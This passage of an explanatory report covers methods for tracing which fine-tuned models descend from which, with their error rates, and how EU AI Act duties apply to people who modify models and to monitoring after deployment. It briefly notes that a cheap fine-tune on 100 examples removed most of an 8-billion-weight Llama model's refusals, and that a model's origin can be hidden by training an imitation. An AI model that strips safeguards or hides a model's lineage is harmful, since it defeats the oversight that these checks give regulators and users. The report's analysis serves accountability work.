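Reconstructing the models' family trees is much easier with access to the weights. Linking the models with the closest weights recovered every parent–child pair in all 25 trees, but did not show which model in each pair was the parent. An earlier method, MoTHer, estimates this from the shape of the weight distribution.

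*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses both weights and behaviour to check one suspected parent and child at a time. The method adds the parent's weights to those of an earlier model the parent came from, then subtracts the child's weights. The result is a new model that represents what fine-tuning removed or altered. The parent, the child and the new model each answer the same 300 questions five times. A small neural network, trained on known families, then checks whether the answers of the child and the new model together account for the parent's.

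On Hugging Face models in a Llama-3.1-8B family, the method recognised 97% of true relationships and wrongly accepted 2% of unrelated pairs. On those in a Qwen2.5-1.5B family, it recognised 99% and wrongly accepted 1%. An older method that compares weights recognised about 80% of true relationships, and wrongly accepted 33% of unrelated pairs in the Llama family and 21% in the Qwen family. The true relationships came from model descriptions on Hugging Face, so the results depend on uploaders having described their models correctly.

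The signal weakens with each generation. In families of small image classifiers, similarity scores peaked at 0.83 to 0.88 for parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents and 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents, while unrelated models mostly scored below 0.2. Someone can also hide a model's origin by training a new network to imitate it. With one reasonably accurate imitation of an image classifier, the method recognised 76% of relationships, down from 99%.

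Lineage checks can greatly reduce the time spent on grading. Suppose one of the 1,000 variants is faulty and 20 others descend from it. At the error rates for the Llama family, checking the rest would flag about 39 variants, including 19 of the 20 descendants. Grading 500 outputs from each flagged variant takes two days, compared with 50 days for all 1,000. In practice, more variants could be falsely flagged, because all the variants in this example share a base model and are harder to tell apart than unrelated models.

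### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

Having access does not oblige anyone to test. The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. The *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025) explain how the Commission interprets these terms.

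Somebody who fine-tunes another company's model becomes the provider of the result only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In its published answers to common questions, the European Commission gives an indicative threshold for this, which is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk (a category for the most capable models) and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

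Ordinary fine-tuning is far below this threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so someone modifying the 8-billion-weight model would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach it. Guo, Chen and colleagues undid most of that model's refusals by training it on 100 examples five times. At 200 tokens per example, that is 100,000 tokens, or one fifty-millionth of the threshold.

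The Commission accepts that few modifications currently qualify and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. The threshold is based on how much computation a modifier used, which is a poor guide to how far behaviour moved. A small fine-tune that removed the refusals of a very capable model might change the model's systemic risk significantly, and so meet the general criterion, while using far less computation than the indicative threshold.

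According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier who passes the threshold only has to document the changes and the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the European Commission (2025) also expects the modifier to notify the Commission. Its guidelines treat the developer who uploads a model to a repository as the provider, so the company hosting the repository is not responsible for the variants it lists. These interpretations are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

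It is less clear who is responsible for a variant below the threshold. The law firm Orrick, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), infers that the original provider remains responsible unless the modifier releases the model under their own name or trademark. Most uploaders on Hugging Face release modified models under their own names, so this exception could cover many variants. But the exception is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that a modifier becomes a provider only after a significant change.

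### Monitoring after deployment

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties continue after release. The European Commission counts every version a provider makes from the same large training run as one model, so the duties also cover a provider's own fine-tunes. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 need not comply until 2 August 2027, and under the same rule, a new version of such a model may also benefit from the later date.

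Separate rules cover the finished systems people build from models. Providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or policing, must monitor them after sale according to a written plan. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the Commission to publish guidance on these plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. Until then, no official template specifies how often to test or how large a change to look for.

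The same regulation postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the monitoring duty for AI in regulated products as applicable since 2 August 2026. This is consistent with the regulation, which postpones the definition of a high-risk system but not the article on monitoring. The duty seems unlikely to have much effect until the definition applies.

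The high-risk rules include a trigger for event-based testing, because a substantial modification may require a new compliance assessment. Systems already in use when the rules start to apply are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. The Commission's general position is that changes to other systems over time have no legal consequences.

Under the Commission's interpretation, most of the variants discussed here can therefore go untested. Consider a LoRA adapter that answers questions about medicines, made from an open model with eight billion weights and published on a hub. Its maker used too little computation to become a provider, and the hub is not one either. The base model's provider does not have to evaluate even the base model for systemic risk unless the Commission designates that model as having such risk. A company that puts the adapter into a regulated medical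 device will have to assess and monitor the device under the high-risk rules. A company that offers it as a chatbot outside the high-risk categories has to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but the Act does not require the company to check how often the chatbot's answers are dangerous.
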